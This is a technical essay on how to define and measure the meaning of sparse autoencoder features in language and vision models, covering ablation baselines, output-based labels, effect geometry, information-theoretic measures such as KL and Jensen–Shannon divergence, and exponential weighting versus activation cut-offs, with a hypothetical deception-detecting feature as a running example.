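The effect of altering a feature is a difference from a baseline, which with SAEs can be either the original state h or the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. The two can differ a lot because a reconstruction misses part of the state.

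If a researcher removes a feature from the reconstruction and compares the result with a normal run, the total change to the state is

(ĥ − ad) − h = −ad − (h − ĥ)

The second term is the reconstruction error, which is not specific to this feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this term by comparing ĥ − ad with ĥ, and Liu and Deng avoid it by comparing h − ad with h. Both comparisons change the state by −ad, but the later layers are not linear, so the same change can have different effects from different starting points. The original state, h, is the better baseline for a claim about the model as people use it. Effects measured from ĥ are effects in a model that runs on approximations of its own states, and they carry over to the original model only if the error does not interact much with the feature.

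### Labels from the output side

A language model can label a feature from its effects on the output as well as from the inputs that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. The first, VocabProj, uses the model's last step, which computes logits by comparing the final state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. VocabProj puts the feature's direction in place of the final state, which takes only one matrix multiplication. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random snippets with and without the feature held at a high value. The label comes from the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

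Only TokenChange is an intervention. VocabProj predicts what an intervention would do, assuming that the feature's direction reaches the output unchanged. Its labels matched the effects of steering less well for features in early layers, which have many layers between them and the output.

To test a label, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two random features. They adjusted the steering strengths to fix the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions, so that the edits had similar impact. A language model then read the label and picked which of the three resulting sets of texts it described. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on the feature's effect on the model's output usually did better on this test than labels based on top-activating inputs, but worse at predicting what activates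 the feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both. The steering test was noisy. Also, a method that describes features through vocabulary tokens may struggle with a feature that tracks something like position in a sentence.

Combining a feature's input and output labels can help. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a manual comparison of 100 pairs of labels, for features whose labels had passed both tests, 41% of the pairs were similar. In 23%, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

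A feature's effects on the output can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features that had never fired on a large collection of text and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from another part of the layers. None of these features would have a meaning under an observational definition restricted to the original text.

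### Reading effects from the weights

Liu and Deng use four facts about a feature's weights, where VocabProj uses one, and they need no text to compute them. Two of the four concern tokens. For the first, they compare the encoder direction with the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, to predict which input tokens activate the feature. For the second, they compare the decoder direction with the vectors for output tokens, as VocabProj does, to predict which tokens the feature makes more likely.

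The other two concern attention, the mechanism by which a model brings in information from earlier tokens. Each attention head, one of several units working in parallel in a layer, computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can look back at. The better a query matches a key, the more information the head takes from that token. Writing norm for the model's rescaling step, and W_Q and W_K for a head's query and key weights, the projections of feature i are

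qᵢ = norm(dᵢ) W_Q and kᵢ = norm(dᵢ) W_K

The first estimates how the feature changes what its token attends to in the next layer, and the second estimates how it changes the attention that token receives from later tokens.

Liu and Deng counted the features that predict particular output tokens by looking at the tokens each feature promoted most. A feature qualified if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and had similar vectors inside the model, and if the scores of its top 100 were concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features qualified in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

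About a quarter of features directly predict output tokens, but that figure depends heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, because the scores had no natural break. With looser cut-offs (the 25th percentile), about half of the Gemma features pass, and with stricter ones (the 75th), 10% do. The spelling test also excludes features that a reader would find meaningful. A deception feature that promoted "lie", "fraud" and "trick" would probably fail because those words are spelled so differently. The pattern across layers is more stable than the overall count. In Gemma, the share is high in the first and last layers and lower in between, while in Llama it rises across the layers from almost zero to over 50%.

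Weights only predict an effect, so Liu and Deng checked the predictions with zero-ablation. For up to 100 features in each of 16 layers, they took the passage that activated the feature most and removed the feature there. The logit of the feature's top predicted token moved by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison, they removed another feature that fired at the same place and had a decoder direction of similar length, but failed the three tests. This moved the logit by about 0.02 to 0.13. The results are good evidence that the projection finds real effects, although effects are easiest to see in the passage that activates a feature most.

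Removing features identified from the weights as strongly focused queries also changed the next layer's attention far more than removing matched features did, in at least 93% of pairs at every layer tested. Such a feature may have no output word that describes it. If its function is to make a later token attend to an earlier name, a label based on the tokens it promotes will not capture this.

Zero-ablation can't test the encoder side in this way, because it removes what the feature writes into the state and doesn't affect which inputs made it fire. Liu and Deng therefore present their results for input tokens as predictions from the weights, supported by a language model's judgement that the tokens belong together.

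### One feature in many contexts

These labels all depend on a feature doing roughly the same thing wherever it is active. Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the effects. They used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the state of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12. One was a standard ReLU SAE. Another, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. The third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, applies that limit across a batch of tokens and trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the large one.

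They expected the answer to depend on the feature's role, which they described with two terms borrowed from programming. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

Three of their five tasks test operations on made-up material. In one, a pattern appears twice in a string of random words, and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time. In another, the prompt attaches labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to find a trigger set among distractors and give its label. The third uses invented rules, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", which the model has to complete. The fourth task, translating single words after a few examples, combines an operation set by the prompt with vocabulary the model has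 to know already. The fifth, naming the country a city is in, tests stored facts.

For the first four tasks, Hoang and colleagues kept features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts the model got right and that met a similar standard within most groups of related prompts. This left between 4 and 78 features per task and SAE. Removing each set lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, by between 4 and 82 percentage points, and always by more than removing random sets of equally active features. Removing nine TopK features lowered accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100% to 18%, compared with 94% for the random sets. The sets therefore matter to the tasks, though not every feature in them necessarily does.

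The country task used a learned mask to pick features that, when swapped between two cities, change the country the model names but leave other facts unchanged. The mask picked thousands of features in each SAE, including 12,900 in the ReLU SAE, a fifth of its dictionary. The value-like group therefore probably includes many features that don't cleanly represent a single country.

Next, they removed each feature on its own in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in logits each time:

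Δ(x) = f(x; ĥ − ad) − f(x; ĥ)

Here f(x; s) is the list of logits when the state after layer 12 is s. The edit always points along −d. The later layers transform it, giving each feature a cloud of effects, one for each context. This method is called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

To compare the effects, they scaled each one to length 1, giving directions v₁ to vₙ, and averaged the similarity of every pair:

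C = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ vᵢ · vₖ, over all pairs with i ≠ k

C is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction, and about 0 if the directions have nothing in common. After excluding features with fewer than eight usable contexts, they checked each feature's cloud of effects for five patterns in order and labelled it with the first that fitted. A cloud with a C of at least 0.8 could be classified as a ray, meaning one consistent direction. The second pattern was an axis, where the effects lie on one line but point both ways. The third was a few separate directions, the fourth was a subspace of up to eight dimensions that held at least 90% of the variation, and the fifth was a steady average direction with small, structured deviations. Clouds that fitted none of these were mostly either diffuse, with effects spread over many dimensions, or undefined, where the evidence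 supported no label.

| | Country task, ReLU | Country task, TopK | Country task, Matryoshka | Other four tasks, all SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features analysed | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |
| One consistent direction (ray) | 5 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Low-dimensional pattern | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Axis or a few separate directions | 12 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 | 74 |
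| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 | 159 |

(The last column includes translation, and counts a feature again for each task that selected it.)

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features, or about one in 425, had a ray. But value-like features showed some low-dimensional pattern much more often than the others, as Hoang and colleagues had expected. Of the 80 labeled features from the other four tasks, 74 were diffuse.

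Many features were left undefined, meaning they failed the test for a ray but didn't qualify as diffuse either, and this limits what one can conclude. The threshold is also strict. With many contexts, a cloud with C = 0.6 would fail, even though its effects would have an average cosine of about 0.77 with their mean direction, which might be consistent enough for some purposes. The results also come from one layer of one small model, measured at the next token. They still give reason to check whether an SAE feature has a single effect on the output before assuming it does.

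### When the meaning is a rule

If a feature's effects differ between contexts, the average M can be wrong in all of them. For example, a feature might help a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt by raising that word's logit by 2. If the word is "apple" in half the prompts and "car" in the other half, the feature raises each word's logit by 1 on average, and a labeller might call it a feature for fruit and vehicles. If the prompts use a thousand different words equally often, the average rise for each is 0.002, and the feature seems to do nothing, although it raises the copied word's logit by 2 on every prompt.

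For a feature like this, the interventional meaning has to be the whole function Δ(x), which maps each context to an effect. M summarizes this function well only when the effects are similar across contexts.

Defenders of the interventional view can accept this, since many ordinary words also work by rule. "Yesterday" refers to a different day depending on when someone says it, but it still has a meaning. Similarly, "copy the word that came next last time" clearly describes what a feature does, even if no list of output tokens could express it.

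*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's functional interpretation as a mapping from the inputs that activate it to the effects of intervening on it. An AI agent proposes descriptions of the inputs, the effects and the link between them, then tests these descriptions and revises any that fail. For 215 features of Gemma-2-2B, the descriptions of both inputs and effects passed. In 29.3% of these features, the inputs and effects expressed the same concept, as in a feature that fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, as in a feature that fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The researchers could not establish a link for the remaining 7%, which included a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

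These figures support the defenders, because most of the features with two sides still had a rule that people could understand. But a language model judged whether each link made sense, and a plausible story can connect almost any two topics. Two researchers who rated 40 of the links without seeing the scores agreed with the model's pass-or-fail verdicts at least 92% of the time. Agreement that a link sounds right is still weaker evidence than showing that the link predicts the feature's effect on a new prompt.

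The defenders' reply works only if the rule is much shorter than a table of the edit's effects and correctly predicts the effects on passages that nobody used to write it. Such a table gives every feature a rule in a trivial sense, since one can make it by running the network on each passage with and without the edit, but it explains nothing about what the feature means.

Some of the diffuse features that Hoang and colleagues found might pass that test. Their method compares effects token by token, so raising "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another counts as two unrelated directions. If the method instead measured the change in the logit of whichever word the prompt called for, a copying feature would have the same effect both times. The drops in accuracy suggest that some of these features have such a consistent role, but those tests removed whole sets of features at once, so they can't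 show which ones.

A researcher could also rewrite the example feature's label as a rule, such as "when a character has something to hide, make false statements by that character more likely". To test the rule, the researcher could zero-ablate the feature in new stories, some with a character who is hiding something and some without. Readers who don't know whether the feature was ablated would then count the false statements. If the feature only made words like "lie" and "fraud" more likely, the count might not change.

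## A feature's meaning as a change in probabilities

The observational definition compares the passages on which a feature fires with all passages, and the interventional definition compares a model's output with and without an edit. Both comparisons describe a change from one set of probabilities to another. Under a third definition, that change is the feature's meaning.

The idea of meaning as a change in probabilities comes from the study of signals. In a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. In *Signals* (2008 draft, finished book 2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed measuring the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the possible states and acts. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*,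 explain Skyrms's formulas with the lanterns that warned Paul Revere of the British army during the American Revolution. If the army is equally likely to come by land or by sea, and one lantern always means land, then seeing one lantern raises the probability of land from 0.5 to 1. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives 1 bit.

### The content and the quantity of a signal

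For Skyrms, the content of a signal s is the full list of these log ratios, one for every state w:

⟨ log₂ [p(w₁ | s) / p(w₁)], log₂ [p(w₂ | s) / p(w₂)], … ⟩

An entry is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. If the signal rules a state out, the entry is minus infinity, so the list for one lantern is +1 for land and −∞ for sea. A second list, in the same form, covers the receiver's acts. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, works out both lists for a game with two states and two acts. When the sender and receiver coordinate perfectly, the two lists have the same entries.

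The quantity of information in a signal is the average of the entries in its list, weighted by the new probabilities. This is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Averaging it over all signals, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the mutual information between signals and states.

Skyrms also applied the theory to signals between parts of a single organism, and a neural network is not very different. The passage is the state, the earlier layers are the sender, and the feature is the signal, which either fires or doesn't. The later layers are the receiver, and the model's output is the act. In the example with 10,000 passages, the feature's firing raises the probability of deception from 1% to 33% and lowers the probability of its absence from 99% to 67%:

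deception: log₂(0.333 / 0.01) = +5.06 bits

no deception: log₂(0.667 / 0.99) = −0.57 bits

KL divergence: ⅓ × 5.06 + ⅔ × (−0.57) = 1.31 bits

When the feature doesn't fire, the entries are −3.28 and +0.01, and the divergence is only about 0.01 bits, because most passages contain no deception anyway. The average over firing and not firing is 0.045 bits. The uncertainty about deception was only 0.081 bits to begin with, so the feature removes a little over half of it.

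### Equal size, different meaning

Suppose a researcher has a balanced set of passages, half of them deceptive. One feature raises the probability of deception from 50% to 90% when it fires, and another lowers it to 10%. Their lists are

first feature: deception +0.85, no deception −2.32

second feature: deception −2.32, no deception +0.85

Both have a KL divergence of 0.53 bits, although the first is a fairly good sign of deception and the second is an equally good sign of honesty. The divergence can't distinguish them because it measures only the size of a meaning, so we need the list to know the meaning itself. Isaac (2017) makes the same point in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, writing that the averaging "erases the particular content".

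Skyrms describes a more extreme case, in which the receiver always chooses the wrong act for the state, but the signal still carries as much information as possible about both states and acts. Similarly, a feature could fire on exactly the deceptive passages and always be followed by a trusting reply, and both quantities would be high.

The divergence also depends on what counts as a state. If each of the 10,000 passages is a separate state, every passage on which the feature fires becomes 37 times as likely, and the divergence is log₂ 37, or 5.21 bits. Any other feature that fires on 270 passages would have the same divergence, even if it fired at random. Weinberger (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information*, calculates the divergence only for a variable that informs a particular decision. For a monitor, this might be whether the passage involves deception. But Martínez points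 out in *Deception as Cooperation* that Skyrms's formulas don't use payoffs, so the divergence would be 1.31 bits whether a missed lie was trivial or disastrous.

### From a list to a label

A list usually has many high entries, so someone still has to choose a label. In Isaac's example, smoke makes fire, danger and low visibility all much more likely.

Picking the highest entry doesn't work. By Bayes' rule, for any concept c,

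p(c | fires) / p(c) = p(fires | c) / p(fires)

The right-hand side is recall divided by the feature's firing rate. The firing rate is 2.7% for every label, so ranking labels by their entries is the same as ranking them by recall. Suppose five of the passages contain lies told at a poker table, and the feature fires on all five. "Poker lies" then gets 5.21 bits and ranks above "deception", which gets 5.06, even though "poker lies" fits only 5 of the 270 firings.

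Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, objects that Skyrms's list leaves out the new probabilities, which a receiver needs to know. He would report both the change and the new probability. "Deception" would then have +5.06 bits and 33%, and "poker lies" +5.21 bits and 2%, so "deception" is fairly clearly the better label. He also objects that the list doesn't identify which state each number belongs to, but concedes that Skyrms could add the names.

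Some evidence suggests that lists of log ratios capture similarity of meaning. Isaac cites experiments by Bullinaria and Levy, who represented each word by how much its presence changed the probabilities of the words around it, then tested these lists on tasks such as finding synonyms. Of their representations, the list with every negative entry replaced by zero did best, and the unaltered list did worst. Isaac regards this as support for the theory, but it supports the use of the positive entries much better than the use of the whole list. The experiments also tested words in a corpus, and features might behave differently.

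A separate objection, which *Propositional content in signalling systems* raises, is that Skyrms's account has trouble explaining how a signal could be wrong.

### Observed and produced shifts

Anyone who reports a change in probabilities has made two choices, and papers often run them together. One is how to measure the change, for example with a list or a KL divergence. The other is what to compare, which includes whether to observe the feature's activation or set it. There are at least four comparisons to choose from:

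- inputs given the activation, p(x | a) against p(x)
- outputs given the activation, p(y | a) against p(y)
- outputs after setting the activation, p(y | do(a)) against p(y)
- the activation after changing the concept in the input, p(a | do(c)) against p(a)

To see how they can differ, suppose the researcher also lets the model continue each passage and counts the continuations in which somebody makes an accusation. The researcher then forces the feature to fire on passages chosen at random and counts again. Finally, the researcher takes some honest passages, rewrites them so that a character lies, and checks how often the feature fires. All the figures are invented:

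| Comparison | Outcome | Before | After | Log ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs given the activation | Passage involves deception | 1% | 33% | +5.06 | 1.31 bits |
| Outputs given the activation | Continuation has an accusation | 2% | 20% | +3.32 | 0.43 bits |
| Outputs after setting the activation | Continuation has an accusation | 2% | 3% | +0.58 | 0.003 bits |
| Activation after changing the input | Feature fires | 2% | 50% | +4.64 | 1.84 bits |

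The second and third comparisons involve the same outcome and the same measure, but one divergence is more than a hundred times the other. Passages on which the feature fires often contain lies, and the model can respond to those lies without using the feature. Replacing KL divergence with another measure would change the last column but wouldn't show that the feature caused an observed shift. Calcott and colleagues propose a causal version of Skyrms's measure for information about acts because a signal can be perfectly correlated with an act it cannot influence.

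The fourth comparison is also an intervention, but on the text instead of the model. The feature fired on 90% of the deceptive passages in the original corpus and on only 50% of the rewritten ones. Perhaps it responds partly to something that usually accompanies lies, such as dialogue, which the rewriting didn't add.

The result depends on what the researcher rewrites. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre changes the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian changes the language and keeps the landmark. The guide uses such pairs to decide which activations to copy between runs. It also notes that the activation of an SAE feature can serve as the measured result. Testing a deception feature requires equally careful pairs, which differ in the lie and in as little else as possible.

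### Comparing next-token distributions

Researchers usually measure an edit's effect on a model's output by comparing the probabilities of the next token with and without the edit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether the choice of metric matters. They compared the probability of the right answer, the logit difference (the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer), and the KL divergence from the model's output on the original prompt.

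Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". They changed the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, and then restored the original output of one attention head at a time. Earlier work had found two heads that make the right answer less likely. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both, but probability detected only one. The altered sentence had already reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so restoring either head could lower it by at most another 0.03.

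The metric also affected where the important computation seemed to be. When Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL by swapping the subjects of prompts, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much total effect as its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as much when they measured logit difference. They recommend logit difference, though they consider KL divergence reasonable for finding the parts of a network that carry out a task.

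Logit difference is closely related to Skyrms's list for acts. A token's logit is the log of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, and the constant cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. If p is the distribution before an edit and p′ the distribution after it, the change in logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is

log [p′(Mary) / p(Mary)] − log [p′(John) / p(John)]

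Logit difference is one token's logit minus another's, so it keeps the direction of a shift between two chosen tokens but ignores all the others. KL divergence covers every token but loses the direction. For example, a head that boosts all names equally has no effect on the logit difference between two of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that logit difference can also improve because an edit damages the model. If the model gave the wrong answer a high probability, any edit that makes its predictions more uniform will lower that probability and look like progress towards the right answer.

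Logit-based metrics suit a label that predicts a particular token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that fire on only one token. Ablating such a feature should make that token less likely, and it lowered the token's logit in 178 of the 208 combinations of SAE and layer they tested. A KL divergence alone would not have shown whether the logit went up or down. With one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, however, the token recovered to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96–98% of the time.

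KL divergence is more useful when nobody knows in advance which tokens a feature affects. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) edits SAE features in Gemma 2 at the token where each is most active, then measures the divergence at every later position. This separates features that mainly affect the next prediction from those that mainly affect later ones. The study discards features whose total divergence, averaged over sequences, is below 0.05.

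Because the divergence is never negative, effects on different prompts can't cancel out. If a copying feature raises the correct word's probability from 50% to 88%, the divergence is 0.47 bits whether the word is "apple" or "car".

Some studies subtract one divergence from another. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), a feature's causal importance is

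KL(original ‖ ablated) − KL(original ‖ reconstructed)

averaged over layers. Here, the reconstructed output comes from running the model on its sparse features, and the ablated output comes from doing so without the feature in question. The formula measures how much further from the original model the ablation takes the output. That is not the same as how much the ablation changes the output. If the ablated and reconstructed outputs differ from the original in opposite ways but by equal amounts, the feature's importance is zero, even though removing it had a clear effect.

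For small edits, there is a simple approximation, which Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gives as

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

The vector δ is the change to the internal state, and the matrix G measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. In 99 measurements on 11 models, the ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The predicted divergence is the same for δ and −δ, so a slight push towards deception and an equally slight push away from it have nearly the same actual divergence, although the signs in their lists are reversed.

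The formula also helps explain why people measure edits by their effects on the output. Changing the coordinates used to describe a model's internal states can change the length of δ, but not the model's behaviour, so the KL divergence between the outputs stays the same.

### The reference distribution

A change in probability depends on the probability you start from. Scarantino includes this in his definition by treating information as relative to background data. In one of his examples, a signal rules out the gym and the office as places where John might be. If you already knew that he was at the gym, the office or the bar, you now know that he is at the bar. Without that knowledge, you have learned much less.

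For the deception feature, the background includes how common deception is. If the feature keeps firing on 90% of deceptive passages and 1.8% of others, its list changes with the corpus:

| Deception in the corpus | Deception when the feature fires | Entry for deception | Entry for no deception | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7% | +5.56 | −0.07 | 0.20 bits |
| 1% | 33.3% | +5.06 | −0.57 | 1.31 bits |
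| 10% | 84.6% | +3.08 | −2.55 | 2.21 bits |

As deception gets rarer, its log ratio rises, but both the KL divergence and the precision fall. A researcher could truthfully report that a feature multiplies the probability of deception by 47 even if 95% of its alarms were false. Neither the list nor the divergence means much unless the researcher also reports the starting probabilities.

On the output side, the reference is usually the unedited model's prediction for the same prompt. If the reference is instead an average over many prompts, part of the measured shift comes from the prompt rather than the edit.

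### Which way round, and which divergence

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. For the deception feature, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 1.31 bits, and the divergence of the old from the new is 0.51 bits. If a feature fired only on deceptive passages, the first divergence would be 6.64 bits, and the second would be infinite because the feature's firing would rule out honest passages, which are 99% of the corpus.

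When someone observes a signal, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is always finite, because conditioning can't make an impossible state possible. This divergence is at most the largest value of −log₂ p(w), which is 6.64 bits here. The divergence between two separate corpora can be infinite, since one may contain a concept that never appears in the other. Next-token distributions avoid infinities in principle because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but estimates from a limited number of sampled replies can still contain zeros.

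Like total variation distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite and doesn't depend on the order. It compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q), and averages the results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

It ranges from 0 to 1 bit. For the two deception features, the measures give:

| Measure | Example feature | Feature that fires only on deception |
|---|---|---|
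| KL of new from old | 1.31 bits | 6.64 bits |
| KL of old from new | 0.51 bits | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.16 bits | 0.96 bits |

Both of these bounded measures give little weight to rare outcomes. Suppose an edit raises the probability of some harmful reply from one in a billion to 1%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.005 bits. Changing a fair coin to one that lands heads 77% of the time gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.058 bits. Yet the KL divergence of new from old is 0.22 bits in both cases.

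KL divergence can also miss the harmful reply if the original distribution comes first, as it does in the formulas of Zhang and Nanda and of *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning*. KL(original ‖ edited) weights each outcome by its probability before the edit. The harmful reply was almost impossible then, so the divergence is only 0.014 bits. With the edited distribution first, it is 0.22 bits. For an edit that makes a 1% behaviour almost disappear, the two figures swap. Researchers should therefore put the edited distribution first to check whether steering has introduced a rare behaviour, and the original first to check whether ablation has removed one.

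## Choosing the shifted distribution: cut-offs and exponential weighting

Before measuring how far a feature shifts a distribution, a researcher has to choose the shifted distribution. The observational definition uses p(x | a > t), which boosts an input that barely passes the threshold as much as one with the highest activation in the corpus. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different choice. It studies vision models and defines a feature's meaning by how the feature reshapes the distribution of natural images.

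Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images, s(x) the feature's activation on image x, and q the reshaped distribution. Zhou and colleagues want q to favour images that activate the feature strongly, which they call faithfulness. They also want q to stay close to p, because people can make sense of natural images. They therefore look for the q with the smallest KL(q ‖ p), requiring either that s(x) > m for every image drawn from q or only that the mean of s under q is at least m.

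Both versions reweight images without changing the network, so the shift is observational. "Faithfulness" here means high activation, not a causal role in the network's output.

### Deriving the two distributions

Suppose every image has to pass the threshold. Let E be the set of images with s(x) > m, and let p_E be p cut off at the threshold and rescaled, so that p_E(x) = p(x) / p(E) inside E and 0 outside. For any q that lies wholly inside E,

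KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_E) − log p(E)

The last term is the same for every such q, and the divergence from p_E is zero only when q equals p_E. The closest distribution is therefore p_E, which the observational definition uses. Its divergence from p is −log p(E), which is larger for features that fire more rarely.

If only the average has to reach m, the solution has a different form:

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β), with Z(β) = Σₓ p(x) exp(βs(x))

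The number β sets the strength of the weighting, and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log of q_β(x) / p(x) is βs(x) − log Z(β), so for any q

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ q_β) + β · (mean of s under q) − log Z(β)

The right β makes the mean of s under q_β exactly m. Any q that meets the requirement has a mean of at least m, so its divergence from p is at least βm − log Z(β), and only q_β reaches that bound. A higher β gives a higher mean, so the right value is easy to find numerically. If natural images have an average activation of m or more, β is 0 and q is p. Zhou and colleagues call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle.

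As a definition of meaning, exponential weighting keeps more information about the feature than a cut-off does. In Skyrms's lists of log ratios, a cut-off gives every image above the threshold the same entry and every other image minus infinity. With exponential weighting, the entry rises by β for each extra unit of activation. Someone who knew p, β and q_β exactly could therefore work out the feature's activation on every natural image, up to a constant, whereas the cut-off distribution shows only which images are above the threshold.

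### A feature with three activation levels

Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 on 90% of images, 1 on 9% and 2 on 1%. The cut-off "above 0" keeps a tenth of the images, and their average activation is 1.1. For exponential weighting to reach the same average, exp(β) has to be 11. The weights are then 0.90, 0.09 × 11 = 0.99 and 0.01 × 11² = 1.21, and dividing by their sum, 3.10, gives the probabilities:

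| | Natural images | Cut-off above 0 | Exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Activation 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Activation 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Average activation | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| KL divergence from natural images | 0 | 2.30 nats | 1.51 nats |

(A nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

Exponential weighting stays closer to the natural distribution, but it puts 29% of its weight on images that don't activate the feature. Images with the same activation keep their natural proportions, so this 29% is a sample of ordinary images, which could easily confuse someone looking for a shared pattern.

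Exponential weighting also gives the strongest images 39% of the weight, about four times as much as the cut-off does. Raising the required average to 1.9 would reduce the silent share to less than 1%, but images with an activation of 2 would get 91% of the weight. The choice of β therefore matters as much as the choice of threshold.

### Three defects of cut-offs

Zhou and colleagues find three defects in cut-offs. They call one of them boundary bias. High activations are rare, so most images that pass a high threshold only just pass it. To measure this, they take the weight above the threshold m and ask what share of it lies within a small margin δ. If f(u) is the density of activations, the share is roughly δ times

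cut-off: f(m) / ∫ f(u) du

exponential weighting: f(m) exp(βm) / ∫ f(u) exp(βu) du

where both integrals run over activations above m. Exponential weighting never has the larger share, because it boosts images well above the threshold more than images near it.

In the example, the cut-off puts 90% of its weight on images with an activation of 1. Exponential weighting puts 45% there if only images above 0 are counted, as they are in the measure. If the silent images are counted too, exponential weighting puts 61% of its weight on images with an activation of 1 or less, so the measure leaves out weak evidence that exponential weighting includes.

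A concentration near the threshold also isn't obviously a bias. If most of a feature's firings are weak, an accurate description of them should contain mostly weak ones. The concentration is a problem for someone who wants to see what activates the feature strongly, but not for someone who wants to know what triggers an alarm set at that threshold.

Another complaint is that cut-offs are unstable, because a small change in the threshold can make the KL divergence infinite. The infinite value reflects how KL divergence treats excluded outcomes more than how much the set of images has changed. Let q₁ have a slightly lower threshold than q₂. If any images lie between the two thresholds, KL(q₁ ‖ q₂) is infinite, because q₂ excludes images that q₁ allows. But KL(q₂ ‖ q₁) is log [p(E₁) / p(E₂)], which is close to zero if few images lie between the thresholds. With exponential weighting, a small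 change in β always gives a small divergence.

Total variation distance is a fairer test, and Zhou and colleagues also use it to measure how fast each distribution changes as its average activation rises. If activations follow a standard normal distribution, the rate is about 0.40 per unit for exponential weighting and at least 1.25 for a cut-off at zero or above, and the second rate grows as the cut-off rises. This is an advantage for exponential weighting, although SAE feature activations are far from normal because they are zero on most inputs.

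Zhou and colleagues call the remaining defect the interpretability gap. When a cut-off and an exponential weighting have the same average activation, the exponential weighting is at least as close to p, because it is defined as the closest distribution to p with that average. If the requirement is instead that every image pass the threshold, the same reasoning favours the cut-off, so the result doesn't show which requirement is better.

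The cut-off distribution is the closest to p of all distributions that lie entirely above the threshold, so any closer distribution must put some weight at or below the threshold. In the three-level example, the divergence falls from 2.30 to 1.51 nats only because silent images regain some probability. Only an experiment can show whether people find the result easier to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues checked their predictions on a toy distribution of points in a plane, with four round clusters and a score from 0 to 8 that depended only on a point's direction from the centre. They matched the average score of the two methods and then raised it by 0.08 to see how much each distribution changed. All the distances here are total variation:

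| Average score | Distance from p, cut-off | Distance from p, exponential | Change, cut-off | Change, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
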